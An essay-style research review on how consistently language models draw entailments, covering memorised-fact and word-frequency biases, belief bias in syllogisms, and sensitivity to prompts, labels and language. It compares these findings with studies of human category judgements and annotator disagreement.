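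McKenna and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate question, whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. When a model answered "true", it was about twice as likely as otherwise to judge that a random premise entailed the hypothesis: 1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. A few of these judgements were correct, since the researchers checked the altered pairs by hand and found that 9.6% were real entailments. Instructing the models to ignore memorized facts made little difference.

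A second control keeps the verb phrases and replaces the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith apples" likewise entails "Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples". A model that uses the meaning of "exports tons of" should therefore give the same answer for both pairs. The table shows recall, the share of true entailments that each model accepted.

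| Names in the pair | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders, such as "location X" | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare real names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common real names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

GPT-3.5 accepted fewer pairs when common names replaced the original ones, but its precision, the share of accepted pairs that were true entailments, rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. For every 100 true entailments in the data, it wrongly accepted about 56 other pairs with the original names and about 25 with the common ones. Familiar statements had made it accept more pairs, whether or not the entailment held.

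Such a bias can make answers very consistent, because true statements never contradict each other. A model that answered "entailment" to every hypothesis it remembered as true and "contradiction" to every one it remembered as false would obey all the transitivity rules. It would still fail on symmetry. For example, it would label "Paris is in France" as contradicting "Paris is in Germany", but "Paris is in Germany" as entailing "Paris is in France".

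It would also be inconsistent across names. It might accept the inference from "Google bought YouTube" to "Google owns YouTube" but reject the same inference for two companies it had never read about. This is a more serious sign of instability, because the inferential role of "bought" would then depend on which companies were named.

### Common and rare words

Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared pairs of verbs from WordNet in which one is a kind of the other, such as "whisper" and "talk", and found that the general verb was about three times as common on average. A model can therefore often predict the direction of an entailment from which phrase was more frequent in its training data. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol",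 and "contains" is the more common phrase.

McKenna and colleagues tested for this bias with random premises and placeholder names, so that neither remembered facts nor the meaning of the sentences could justify a "yes". The three models were still 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a hypothesis with a more common verb phrase than the premise's as one with a rarer verb phrase.

Word frequency is an especially difficult cue for consistency tests to detect. Suppose a model answered "entailment" whenever the hypothesis used a more common word than the premise, and "neutral" otherwise. It would never break transitivity, because if H is more common than P and Z is more common than H, then Z is more common than P. It would also correctly answer that "spaniel" entails "dog" and not the reverse. Of the usual rules, it would break only reflexivity, since no word is more common than itself. One could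 expose the model's reliance on frequency more directly by asking whether a spaniel is a cat, or by using pairs in which the general word is rarer, such as "dog" and "canine".

### What counterfactual training changed

If models rely on remembered facts, one remedy is to train them on inferences that memory can't help with. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used news articles to build entailment graphs, showing which verb phrases entail others for certain types of name. They then filled in random names to make 11,000 training pairs, half of them entailments. For example, the premise that Steve Jobs was assassinated in London is false, but it entails that he died in London.

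The training greatly reduced attestation bias in all four models tested. This bias is the difference between how often a model accepted hypotheses it judged true and how often it accepted the others, when each hypothesis was paired with a random premise. The gap fell from 23 percentage points to 6 for Llama 3 8B, and from 19 to 8 for Llama 3 70B. Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced it less. On pairs with common names swapped in, Llama 3 8B's overall score rose from 59 to 71 after training.

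However, swapping names doesn't change the verb phrases, so part of that gain could come from word frequency. Cheng, Wang and Steedman found a strong frequency cue in the graph training data, where the hypothesis's verb phrase in entailments was nearly six times as common as the premise's. They divided a test set into pairs where this cue gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. Higher scores below mean that a model better separates entailments from other pairs.

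| Model | Frequency helps: before | After training | Frequency misleads: before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement was on pairs where frequency already gave the right answer. The models relied less on remembered statements, but there is little sign here that they had learned more about what the verbs entail. Cheng, Wang and Steedman see frequency as a stand-in for generality, which explains why learning it helps on ordinary test sets.

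### Believable conclusions

Syllogisms are another way to test whether a model relies on inference or on remembered facts. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, usually with words such as "all", "some" and "no", and is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, although its conclusion is false. The conclusion of "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is true, but the argument is invalid because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A model that judges validity by whether the conclusion matches remembered facts will get both wrong.

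These examples come from Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*. They gave 14 models 40 syllogisms in four versions: the original, one with the premises in reverse order, one with nonsense words, and one with both changes. The models judged validity correctly 81.7% of the time. Poddar and colleagues also report a score of 56.2% for "natural language understanding" and conclude from it that models struggle to judge plausibility.

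The results don't support that claim, because the models were asked only whether each conclusion followed, not whether it was plausible. The believability score compares those same answers with a second set of labels. The two sets of labels agree on 82 of the 160 items, so a model that judged validity perfectly would score 51% on believability. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6% on validity and 51.7% on believability, which is about what a model that followed the instructions should get.

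Their measure of belief bias is more useful but also flawed. It is a model's accuracy on items where validity and believability agree, minus its accuracy where they conflict, and it averaged 10.8 points. But 122 of the 160 conclusions count as unbelievable, including all the nonsense ones, so a tendency to answer "incorrect" inflates the measure. A model that always gave that answer would be right on 64 of the 82 items where the labels agree and 20 of the 78 where they conflict. Its belief bias would be 52 points, even though it ignored believability.

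More generally, a model that ignores believability should show a bias of about

52.4 × (share of invalid syllogisms rejected − share of valid syllogisms accepted)

points. Both shares can be worked out from the precision and recall that Poddar and colleagues publish.

| Model | Reported belief bias | Expected from preferred answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +46.9 | +42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +31.6 | +23.1 |
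| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | +28.0 | +29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +12.5 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 |
| Average of all 14 models | +10.8 | +6.9 |

Llama 3.2 3B seems to have the worst belief bias mainly because it answered "incorrect" to almost everything. Gemma's score is negative because it usually answered "correct". After adjusting for these tendencies to favour one answer, about four points of the average belief bias remain, which may reflect a real effect of believability.

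In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) calculate the effect of plausibility separately for valid and invalid syllogisms, then average the two, so a model that always gives the same answer can't inflate the result. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without written reasoning, it accepted every valid syllogism with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with an implausible one. It rejected 98% of the invalid syllogisms with implausible conclusions and 68% of those with plausible ones. The average effect was 35 points, which fell to 10 when the model reasoned step by step. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21 points to 1.

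A 2026 SemEval competition likewise measures systems' preference for one answer separately from their preference for plausible conclusions. It ranks systems by accuracy divided by the average of the two biases. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper by one entrant, found that on a small test set this ratio could over-penalise accurate systems with little bias.

Like attestation bias, believability can raise or lower consistency. A model that accepts only true conclusions will never accept both a conclusion and its denial, but it will change its answer when nonsense words replace the real ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer to the original and nonsense versions 81.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 99.2% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B's 92.1% is less impressive than it looks because the model answered "incorrect" so often.

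### Whether remembered facts belong to the concept

One objection to these controls is that a test that excluded everything the model remembers might also exclude what it was meant to measure. "Spaniels are dogs" is a remembered fact, but according to conceptual role semantics it is also part of what "spaniel" means. Poliak and colleagues grant that relying on background knowledge about the world, unlike relying on quirks of a dataset, may be a legitimate part of understanding language. Blanck and colleagues suggest that, since NLI permits such knowledge, judgements about whether a hypothesis must be true should consider only situations similar enough to the real world.

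The reply defends the use of facts that connect one word to another well, but it doesn't excuse attestation bias. A model can use "spaniels are dogs" to get from "Rex is a spaniel" to "Rex is a dog", and its answer will change if the premise is changed to "Rex is a Siamese cat". A model with attestation bias has memorised that Rex is a dog and accepts the hypothesis in both cases. Changing the premise or renaming the dog distinguishes these models without removing any of their knowledge about spaniels.

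It is harder to say how much of the real world to hold fixed when judging entailment. If we consider only situations that match George Bush's actual career, then "George Bush is a politician from Texas" is true in all of them. On the strict reading of entailment, any premise would then entail it, and the models that accepted it after a random premise would have been right. McKenna and colleagues avoid this problem by treating entailment as depending only on the verb phrases, which seems the better choice for a test of what words mean. But their control needs hypotheses that could have been false, so it would not work for one such as "Spaniels are dogs", which is arguably true in every situation.

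### What swapped names and invented words can rule out

Suppose a model still answers correctly after one of these changes. Some explanations of its success become much less likely, but others remain.

| Change to the test | Largely rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random premise, same hypothesis | Accepting the hypothesis from memory or for its wording | Word frequency; a habit of answering "no" |
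| New names, same verbs and nouns | Memory of the particular statement | Word frequency, word overlap and telltale words |
| Invented nouns | Stored facts about the nouns, and their frequency | Word overlap, telltale words and a preferred answer |

Failure is harder to interpret because a model may know facts about the real people and places named. It may reject "Elon Musk was the Governor of Paris, so Elon Musk is a politician from Paris" because it knows the conclusion is false. This could explain why all three of McKenna and colleagues' models accepted fewer entailments with common names than with rare ones. A model whose knowledge overrides the premise in this way may still know that governors are politicians.

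Invented words avoid that conflict, but they change what is tested. In "All blargs are zimons", only "all" and "are" have an established inferential role. Success suggests that the model has a stable grasp of the logical vocabulary, but it is not evidence about the model's concept of a dog. A model may also fail only because the sentence is unfamiliar, as with the invented comparatives in Jiang and Zhai's ordering tests.

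Invented words do not remove every bias either. Sadhu and colleagues used them throughout their tests with changing evidence and still found a significant bias towards earlier beliefs in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning.

A better test of the concept of a dog would keep the real words "spaniel", "dog" and "cat" but use a name that appears in no training text. It would vary the premise while keeping the hypothesis fixed, and include pairs where the general word is the rarer one. Even then, passing would not prove that the model used the words' meanings. McKenna and colleagues found that their models kept some ability that neither memory nor frequency explained, and left open whether it came from real inference or another, unidentified bias.

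## Changes of prompt, wording and language

Asking a model whether "Rex is a spaniel" entails "Rex is a dog" requires choosing an instruction, label names and an order for the options. These choices don't affect whether the entailment holds, but models' answers often depend on them. When an answer changes with the prompt, either the model's concept of a spaniel doesn't stably include being a dog, or it does and the prompt interferes with the answer.

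### Instructions and question forms

In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models the same SNLI pairs with four different instructions. One was neutral, and each of the others stressed support, conflict or missing information. Qwen3-4B gave more than one label to 24% of the pairs, Mistral 7B to 35% and SmolLM2 1.7B to 57%. Qwen recognised 81% of the contradictions with the neutral instruction, 97% when the instruction stressed conflict, and 54% when it stressed missing information.

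But these instructions don't all describe the same task. A person asked to watch for missing information should call more pairs neutral, so some of the changes may have occurred because the models followed instructions.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, kept the task the same and varied the form of the question. They asked 29 models about inferences with "probably", "might" and "must", such as whether somebody who is probably going to a party might be there. The models mostly answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. Average accuracy ranged only from 67.6% to 71.4% across five forms, including "Is it true that…?" and "Does it follow that…?", but for negative questions it ranged from 29.2% ("Does it not follow that…?") to 58.4% ("Is it false that…?").

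Hasan and colleagues point out that a question with "not" can sound like a request for agreement. They therefore compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". With the "not" wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If "Is it not correct that…?" means "Surely it is correct that…?", every right answer is reversed and Sonnet's score becomes 82.5%. On the same reading, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 79.2% and Gemma 4 12B 86.3%, while a model that always said "yes" would score 73%. All three models probably took the question as rhetorical and drew much the same inferences as they did with "incorrect" and "invalid".

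Other models gave one answer most of the time. Qwen3 0.6B accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences in the positive questions, but also 97% of the invalid ones. Only 10 of the 29 models were right more than half the time on both kinds of inference.

### Labels, order and examples

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) changed the option labels or the order of the options in 60 reasoning questions. They also repeated each question unchanged to see how many answers would change anyway. For 18 model versions at temperature zero, new labels changed 6.7 more answers per 100 than repetition did, and a new order changed 8.2 more. The figures for ten other versions were 11.8 and 16.6. For 13 versions whose requests left the temperature unset, both figures were below 1. The groups contain different models, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of temperature.

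Accuracy can stay the same despite these changes. GPT-4o got 39 of 50 questions right with either set of labels, but 11 of its answers differed: five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed only four answers.

For yes-or-no judgements the effect can be much larger. *Safety-Flag* (2026) had models decide whether to flag texts, then swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of texts, Gemma 2 9B flagged 26% of the acceptable ones and missed 6% of the bad ones before the swap. Afterwards it flagged 4% of the acceptable ones and missed 46% of the bad ones. Rewording the instruction hardly changed its results.

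The wording of the answer options also affects models' answers. When *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" in English, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

A model that prefers "no" could be favouring the word itself, its place in the list, or negative answers to any question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these by asking ten leading models about moral dilemmas in every combination of question, label and order. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the same test, but with neutral labels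 it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer, both when asked if it approved of an action and when asked if it opposed it.

A common precaution is to shuffle the answer options. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) randomly assigns the letters A, B and C to the three NLI labels for each pair. Over many pairs, this stops a model's preference for one letter from favouring one label, but the preference can still change the answer to any single pair.

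Some prompts also include solved examples. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes earlier research in which reordering the examples changed accuracy greatly, though models given hundreds of examples were much less sensitive. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) rotated the NLI labels in its examples, so that entailments were labelled "neutral", and found that small models could not adopt the new meanings. A few examples evidently don't override the meanings these models already attach to the label words.

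### An option to say "unknown"

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked three models whether conclusions were true or false given some premises, which always settled the answer. Given "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Moving the option changed how often they chose it by at most 4.1 points, and raising the temperature from 0 to 2 changed it by at most 7.4 points. On 66% of the questions where the models first chose "Unknown", they chose it again in all three further runs, so random sampling explains little of the effect.

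Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option and asked those questions again. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that they could have answered the first time. But guessing would give 50%. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which equals 66% when *k* is 32%. On this estimate, the models could answer about a third of the questions, and "Unknown" was an accurate response to the others. A separate check gives a similar figure. In 41% of these cases, the model's written reasoning had reached the correct answer before the model chose "Unknown".

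Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. This fits the estimate, since a model that is really uncertain would choose whatever third option was available. In consistency tests, guesses can therefore look like judgements when the model must choose between "true" and "false". If a third option is offered, the model may choose it in some cases where it could have made a judgement.

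### Hypotheses the model itself accepts as equivalent

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, had earlier tested classifiers that take only a premise and a hypothesis, with no instruction. For each of six classifiers trained on MNLI, they kept only the pairs it had labelled correctly. Another model wrote five new versions of each hypothesis, such as "The sweat had built up on his face" for "Sweat built up upon his face". A version counted only if the classifier under test predicted that it and the original entailed each other. Two human judges also checked a sample of the new versions and found 99% equivalent to the originals.

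At least one of the five rewordings changed the label for 12.9% of MNLI pairs on average, and for 23.7% of pairs from SNLI and ANLI. For MNLI, the average rate per rewording is between 2.6%, if no pair changed label more than once, and 12.9%, if all five rewordings changed the label for the same pairs.

Each of these changes breaks a transitivity rule, because the classifier had accepted the two hypotheses as equivalent. A misleading instruction can't explain the changes, so they are better evidence that judgements about the sentences themselves are unstable. However, the classifiers are small and old.

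### The same question in two forms

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, extended the idea to a chat model, GPT-3.5. They began from Gottlob Frege's observation that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet in different ways. Someone who knows this should give the same answers about both. Their "multisense" test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question in English.
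2. In a separate request, it paraphrases the question or translates it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish.
3. It answers its own new version.
4. The researchers check whether the two answers mean the same, whether or not they are correct.

The model writes the second version itself, so if its answers differ, the reason is unlikely to be that it never treated the two versions as equivalent. Ohmer and colleagues also asked some questions twice in identical words to measure random variation. On questions about Olympic downhill medals, the model's answers agreed 88.9% of the time when the question was repeated exactly and 61.5% when it was paraphrased.

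On XNLI, a multilingual version of the MNLI task, agreement with the original English answers ranged from 51.2% for German to 82.8%. Ohmer and colleagues then changed the instruction and the sentences separately:

| Second version | Only the instruction changed | Only the sentences changed |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 64.0% | 86.7% |
| German | 57.9% | 88.5% |
| Italian | 60.9% | 88.9% |
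| Dutch | 77.9% | 88.6% |
| Swedish | 82.4% | 88.6% |

Changing the instruction reduced agreement more in every row. With the English instruction, agreement was about the same in all four foreign languages, so most of the inconsistency came from how the model understood the request. The pattern was the opposite for reading comprehension, where the instruction is simpler.

Poor translation could produce the same results. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that "every second glass" had become "each additional glass" in the German version of a mathematics test translated by people, so the two versions had different right answers. Native speakers judged most of GPT-3.5's translated instructions to be accurate. When Ohmer and colleagues replaced the model's translations of the test sentences with reference translations, agreement fell in six of seven cases.

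The accuracy of newer models still varies between languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several with over 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

### Whether consistent errors are better evidence

Suppose a model gives Rabat as the capital of Morocco in both English and German. It may have one belief that it can express in both languages, or it may have learned the fact separately in each. Ohmer and colleagues argue that a single belief is more likely if the model answers "Marrakesh" both times, because otherwise it would have had to learn the same mistake twice. They found that GPT-3.5 was always more consistent when its English answer was right than when it was wrong, and concluded that it had learned many of its right answers separately in each language.

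To illustrate the argument with three-way NLI, suppose a model with one shared understanding of English and German repeats in German 95% of its right English answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that a model that learned each language separately is right 70% of the time in German, whatever it answered in English, and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong labels.

- A repeated right answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, in favour of shared understanding.
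- A repeated wrong answer has a ratio of 0.80/0.15, or about 5.3.

But suppose the second model answers "neutral" whenever it is unsure, in any language, and so repeats 60% of its errors. The ratio for a repeated error then falls to 0.80/0.60, or about 1.3, and repeated errors are no longer better evidence than right answers.

Bias towards one answer can make a model look consistent across languages. In *SWORD* (2026), which tests true-or-false judgements in several languages, Qwen3 models looked equally stable in Western and Asian languages on false statements, but only because they tended to answer "False". The same bias would make them consistently wrong about true statements. Having only two options makes the problem worse, because any two wrong answers to the same question must match. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids rewarding matching wrong answers by taking only the claims a model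 judges correctly in English and counting how many it also judges correctly in another language.

The argument is therefore strongest for open questions with an unusual wrong answer. Even then, a popular misconception may appear in the training text in both languages.

Inconsistent errors are also ambiguous. A model is more likely to be wrong when its preference between answers is weak, and a small change of wording can then switch its answer. Ohmer and colleagues repeated identical prompts, but this may not fully account for the effect, because they used a temperature of 0.2, which turns a 60–40 preference between two answers into 88–12. Identical prompts would then usually give identical answers, even where a slight change of wording could reverse them. Ohmer and colleagues say that the test mainly provides negative evidence, since a model could pass by mastering each form separately.

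### An unstable concept or a disturbed answer

A prompt that pushes every answer towards the letter A may leave a model's concept of a dog intact, even under the strict definition of a stable concept. That definition requires the concept to have the same inferential role in every wording that preserves the meaning, but the role consists of inferences about things like dogs and spaniels, which don't include a preference for the letter A.

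Huang's results support this for moral judgements. Besides asking yes-or-no questions, Huang had the models rate each course of action on a scale and state a decision in their own words. Each model's free-text decisions correlated closely with its ratings across the dilemmas (median correlation 0.87), and just as closely with its yes-or-no answers once Huang had averaged out the effects of format.

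Huang also found that format mattered most where a model's ratings showed it to be nearly undecided. A simple formula describes this. If θ is the model's leaning, *m* is the push from the format and *s* is how gradually its answers change, the probability of choosing a course is

σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

With *m* and *s* both 0.2, a model with no leaning chooses the course 73% of the time in one format and 27% in the other. A model with a leaning of 0.8 chooses it 99% and 95% of the time. The same change in format reverses the first model's usual answer but barely affects the second's, so a change of answer may show only that the model was close to undecided.

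A third possibility for NLI is that the unstable concept is entailment rather than "dog" or "spaniel". GPT-3.5's trouble with the XNLI instruction fits this explanation, since the instruction has to convey what the three labels mean.

### Separating format from content

If researchers could blame any failure on the prompt, no result would count against a stable concept. They need a design in which the two explanations predict different results. One can ask about the same inference in several wordings, put every wording into every format, and repeat each combination. In this invented example, a model answers each combination 20 times, and the figures show how often it says "entailment":

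| Wording of the pair | Label words | Letters, entailment first | Letters, entailment last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rex is a spaniel" / "Rex is a dog" | 95% | 90% | 55% | 80% |
| "My spaniel is called Rex" / "My dog is called Rex" | 95% | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| "The spaniel over there is Rex" / "The dog over there is Rex" | 95% | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| Average | 95% | 90% | 55% | 80% |

The variance, in squared percentage points, divides as follows:

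1. The format averages differ from 80% by +15, +10 and −25 points. The mean of the squares is (225 + 100 + 625)/3, or about 317.
2. The wording averages don't differ at all, so wording contributes 0.
3. The nine individual figures have a total variance of about 328, which leaves 11 for random sampling and for any format effect that depends on the wording.
4. The repeats show how much of this to expect from sampling. A share *p* based on 20 answers has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/20, which predicts a remainder of about 28 here. The observed 11 is therefore no sign of anything else.

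This model's judgement is steady across the three wordings, but one answer format lowers its accuracy. If the rows and columns were exchanged, the wordings would average 95%, 90% and 55%, and the formats would all average 80%. Overall accuracy would be the same, but the variance of 317 would come from the wording. That would be evidence that the inference from "spaniel" to "dog" depends on the sentence it appears in.

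The test also needs pairs with other correct labels, such as "My spaniel is called Rex" with "My cat is called Rex", to detect a model that ignores the sentences. The different wordings must also keep the same meaning. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, warns that a paraphrase that changes what is being measured is a different instrument. Kim and colleagues' instructions would not meet this requirement.

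A study with several concepts and several models can also test whether the format changes which inferences each model handles best. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a ratio for preferences that could be adapted to this test. The ratio divides the variance in a model's ordering that depends on the instrument by the sum of that variance and the variance that stays the same across instruments. If the ratio is near 1, the result describes a model combined with a particular prompt and would be a poor basis for any claim about the model's concepts.

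Adding more sentences, the usual way to make a test more reliable, helps little if most of the variance comes from the prompt. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a measurement taken with probes had a reliability of 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1, for comparing models when it used one prompt format. The paper calculated that an unlimited number of sentences would raise this only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of formats would raise it to 0.541.

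## How consistent people are

We accept that people have concepts even though they change their answers and break consistency rules. How often they do so, and on which questions, gives a rough standard for judging language models. If a person can know what furniture is and still waver over whether bookends are furniture, then a model's wavering over bookends is little evidence that it lacks the concept.

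### Asking the same person twice

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. The students answered consistently about typical members, such as a chair as furniture, and about unrelated items, such as a cucumber as furniture. On items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers.

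*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that students changed 12% of their answers between sessions a month apart. A textbook chapter, *5.2 Nature of Categories*, puts the rate for borderline items at up to 22%. Even that rate is compatible with a fairly strong preference. If someone says "yes" with probability *p* each time, two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 22% when *p* is about 0.87.

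Verheyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 60 students and 132 items, most of them borderline. The students changed 16% of their answers about fish, sports and tools, and 19% of those about improvised categories such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight items got the same answer both times from every student, all of them clear members such as goldfish, tennis and hammer.

A person's answer can change because they apply the same criterion more strictly or because they switch to another one. Chess is a sport if sports are competitive games, but not if they require physical effort. Verheyen and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the students into two groups for each category, according to the criterion their answers fitted best. Between sessions, 73% of the students moved to the other group for at least one category. This figure may overstate how many students switched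 criteria, because a few random changes could move someone whose answers fitted both criteria about equally well.

### Accepting both steps but not the conclusion

Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, looked for cases in which people accept that an X is a Y and that a Y is a Z, but deny that an X is a Z. In the first experiment, 20 students judged whether 80 objects belonged to subcategories such as chairs and lamps, and whether the objects and the subcategories were furniture. In the second, 22 students judged 121 objects in eight categories. These were some of the results:

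| First step | Second step | Accepted both steps, denied the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A car headlight is a lamp | A lamp is furniture | 15 of 18 students |
| A car seat is a chair | A chair is furniture | 10 of 20 |
| A vulture is a bird | A bird is a pet | 17 of 17 |
| A husky in a sled team is a dog | A dog is a pet | 12 of 22 |

The totals in the last column include only students who accepted the second step. In these cases, students broke transitivity 22% of the time in the first experiment and 21% in the second. If we count only cases where they accepted both steps, as in Li and colleagues' conditional violation rate, the figures rise to 34% and 36%.

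These rates are far above the 6% to 10% at which Wu and Last's classifiers broke the corresponding rule for entailment. But Hampton chose the objects to produce broken chains in about a quarter of cases, so the comparison doesn't show that the classifiers were more consistent than people.

One explanation is that the words are ambiguous, and a headlight is a "lamp" only in a sense that has nothing to do with furniture. In that case, students who kept to one sense should have said that a headlight is neither a lamp nor furniture. Hampton checked this for 44 objects that had divided the students. He found 230 responses that put the object in neither category, but also 232 that put it in both. Ambiguity could therefore explain only about half of the objects.

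Hampton concluded that the students were not being illogical, but had taken "a bird is a pet" to mean that birds are typically pets. A claim about what is typical allows exceptions, as "birds fly" does. At the end of the second experiment, just after judging the exceptions, the students rated the second steps again and were no less confident in them. Hampton expected most of them to deny that *all* chairs are furniture, but didn't ask them.

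A model that gave the same answers as people about birds, pets and vultures would fail an ordinary transitivity test. Its answers deserve the same charitable interpretation as theirs, unless the prompt makes clear that the statements have no exceptions.

### Belief bias in syllogisms

People show belief bias too. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted 89% of valid syllogisms with believable conclusions but 56% of valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. For invalid syllogisms, the figures were 71% and 10%. Believability therefore raised acceptance by 33 points for valid syllogisms and 61 for invalid ones, or 47 on average. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured an effect of 35 points for Qwen2.5-32B without written reasoning, though on different syllogisms.

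Someone who accepts the invalid argument that roses are flowers because both need water still knows what roses and flowers are, but is mistaken about what follows from the premises. Likewise, a model's belief bias is weak evidence that it lacks the concepts in the argument.

### Disagreement over entailment

Most research on human NLI judgements compares different people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected about 50 ratings for each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. Removing unreliable ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

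If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around a single value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by fitting both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to some of the ratings, then checking which better predicted the rest. For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. Raters were split, for example, over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

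Extra context increased the disagreement. In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort to read, which may explain part of the increase.

Raters can split in this way even if each is perfectly consistent. One person may always treat swatting as forceful, while another never does. The split is therefore a better reason to doubt that there is a single correct label than to doubt that individuals are consistent.

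People disagree most about neutral pairs. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) argue in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* that the neutral label covers two situations. A reader may find no good reason for either entailment or contradiction, or may find good reasons for both, usually because the sentences have two interpretations. We would expect only readers in the second situation to switch between entailment and contradiction when asked again.

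*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024) tested whether annotators stood by their own labels. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 labels, with their reasons, without being told who had written them. They upheld 88.6% of their own. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) after Weber-Genzel and colleagues excluded the labels that annotators no longer accepted from their own earlier work.

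The annotators did not uphold about 11% of their own labels. This is close to the 12% of answers that McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed without seeing anyone's reasons, so some of the annotators' reversals may be ordinary drift. But when an annotator withdrew an entailment or contradiction label, the other annotators usually rejected it too, which suggests that many of the reversals were corrections.

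### Matching the spread of human answers

Madaan and colleagues compared models with people using ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels for each pair of sentences. In one pair, the premise is that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Sixty-nine people labelled the pair a contradiction and 31 labelled it neutral. The largest Llama 3.1 model labelled it neutral, which counts as an error even though nearly a third of the people gave the same label.

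To compare whole distributions, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a human distribution P, a model distribution Q and their average M, it is

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A model that gave neutral 90% and contradiction 10% on the Cuba pair would score about 0.29, while one that gave them 35% and 65% would score almost 0.

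All six models matched the human distributions better than chance, but much less closely than two groups of people matched each other. Larger models matched better, and the match improved steadily during training. These were base models from 2023 and 2024, without the further training that chatbots receive.

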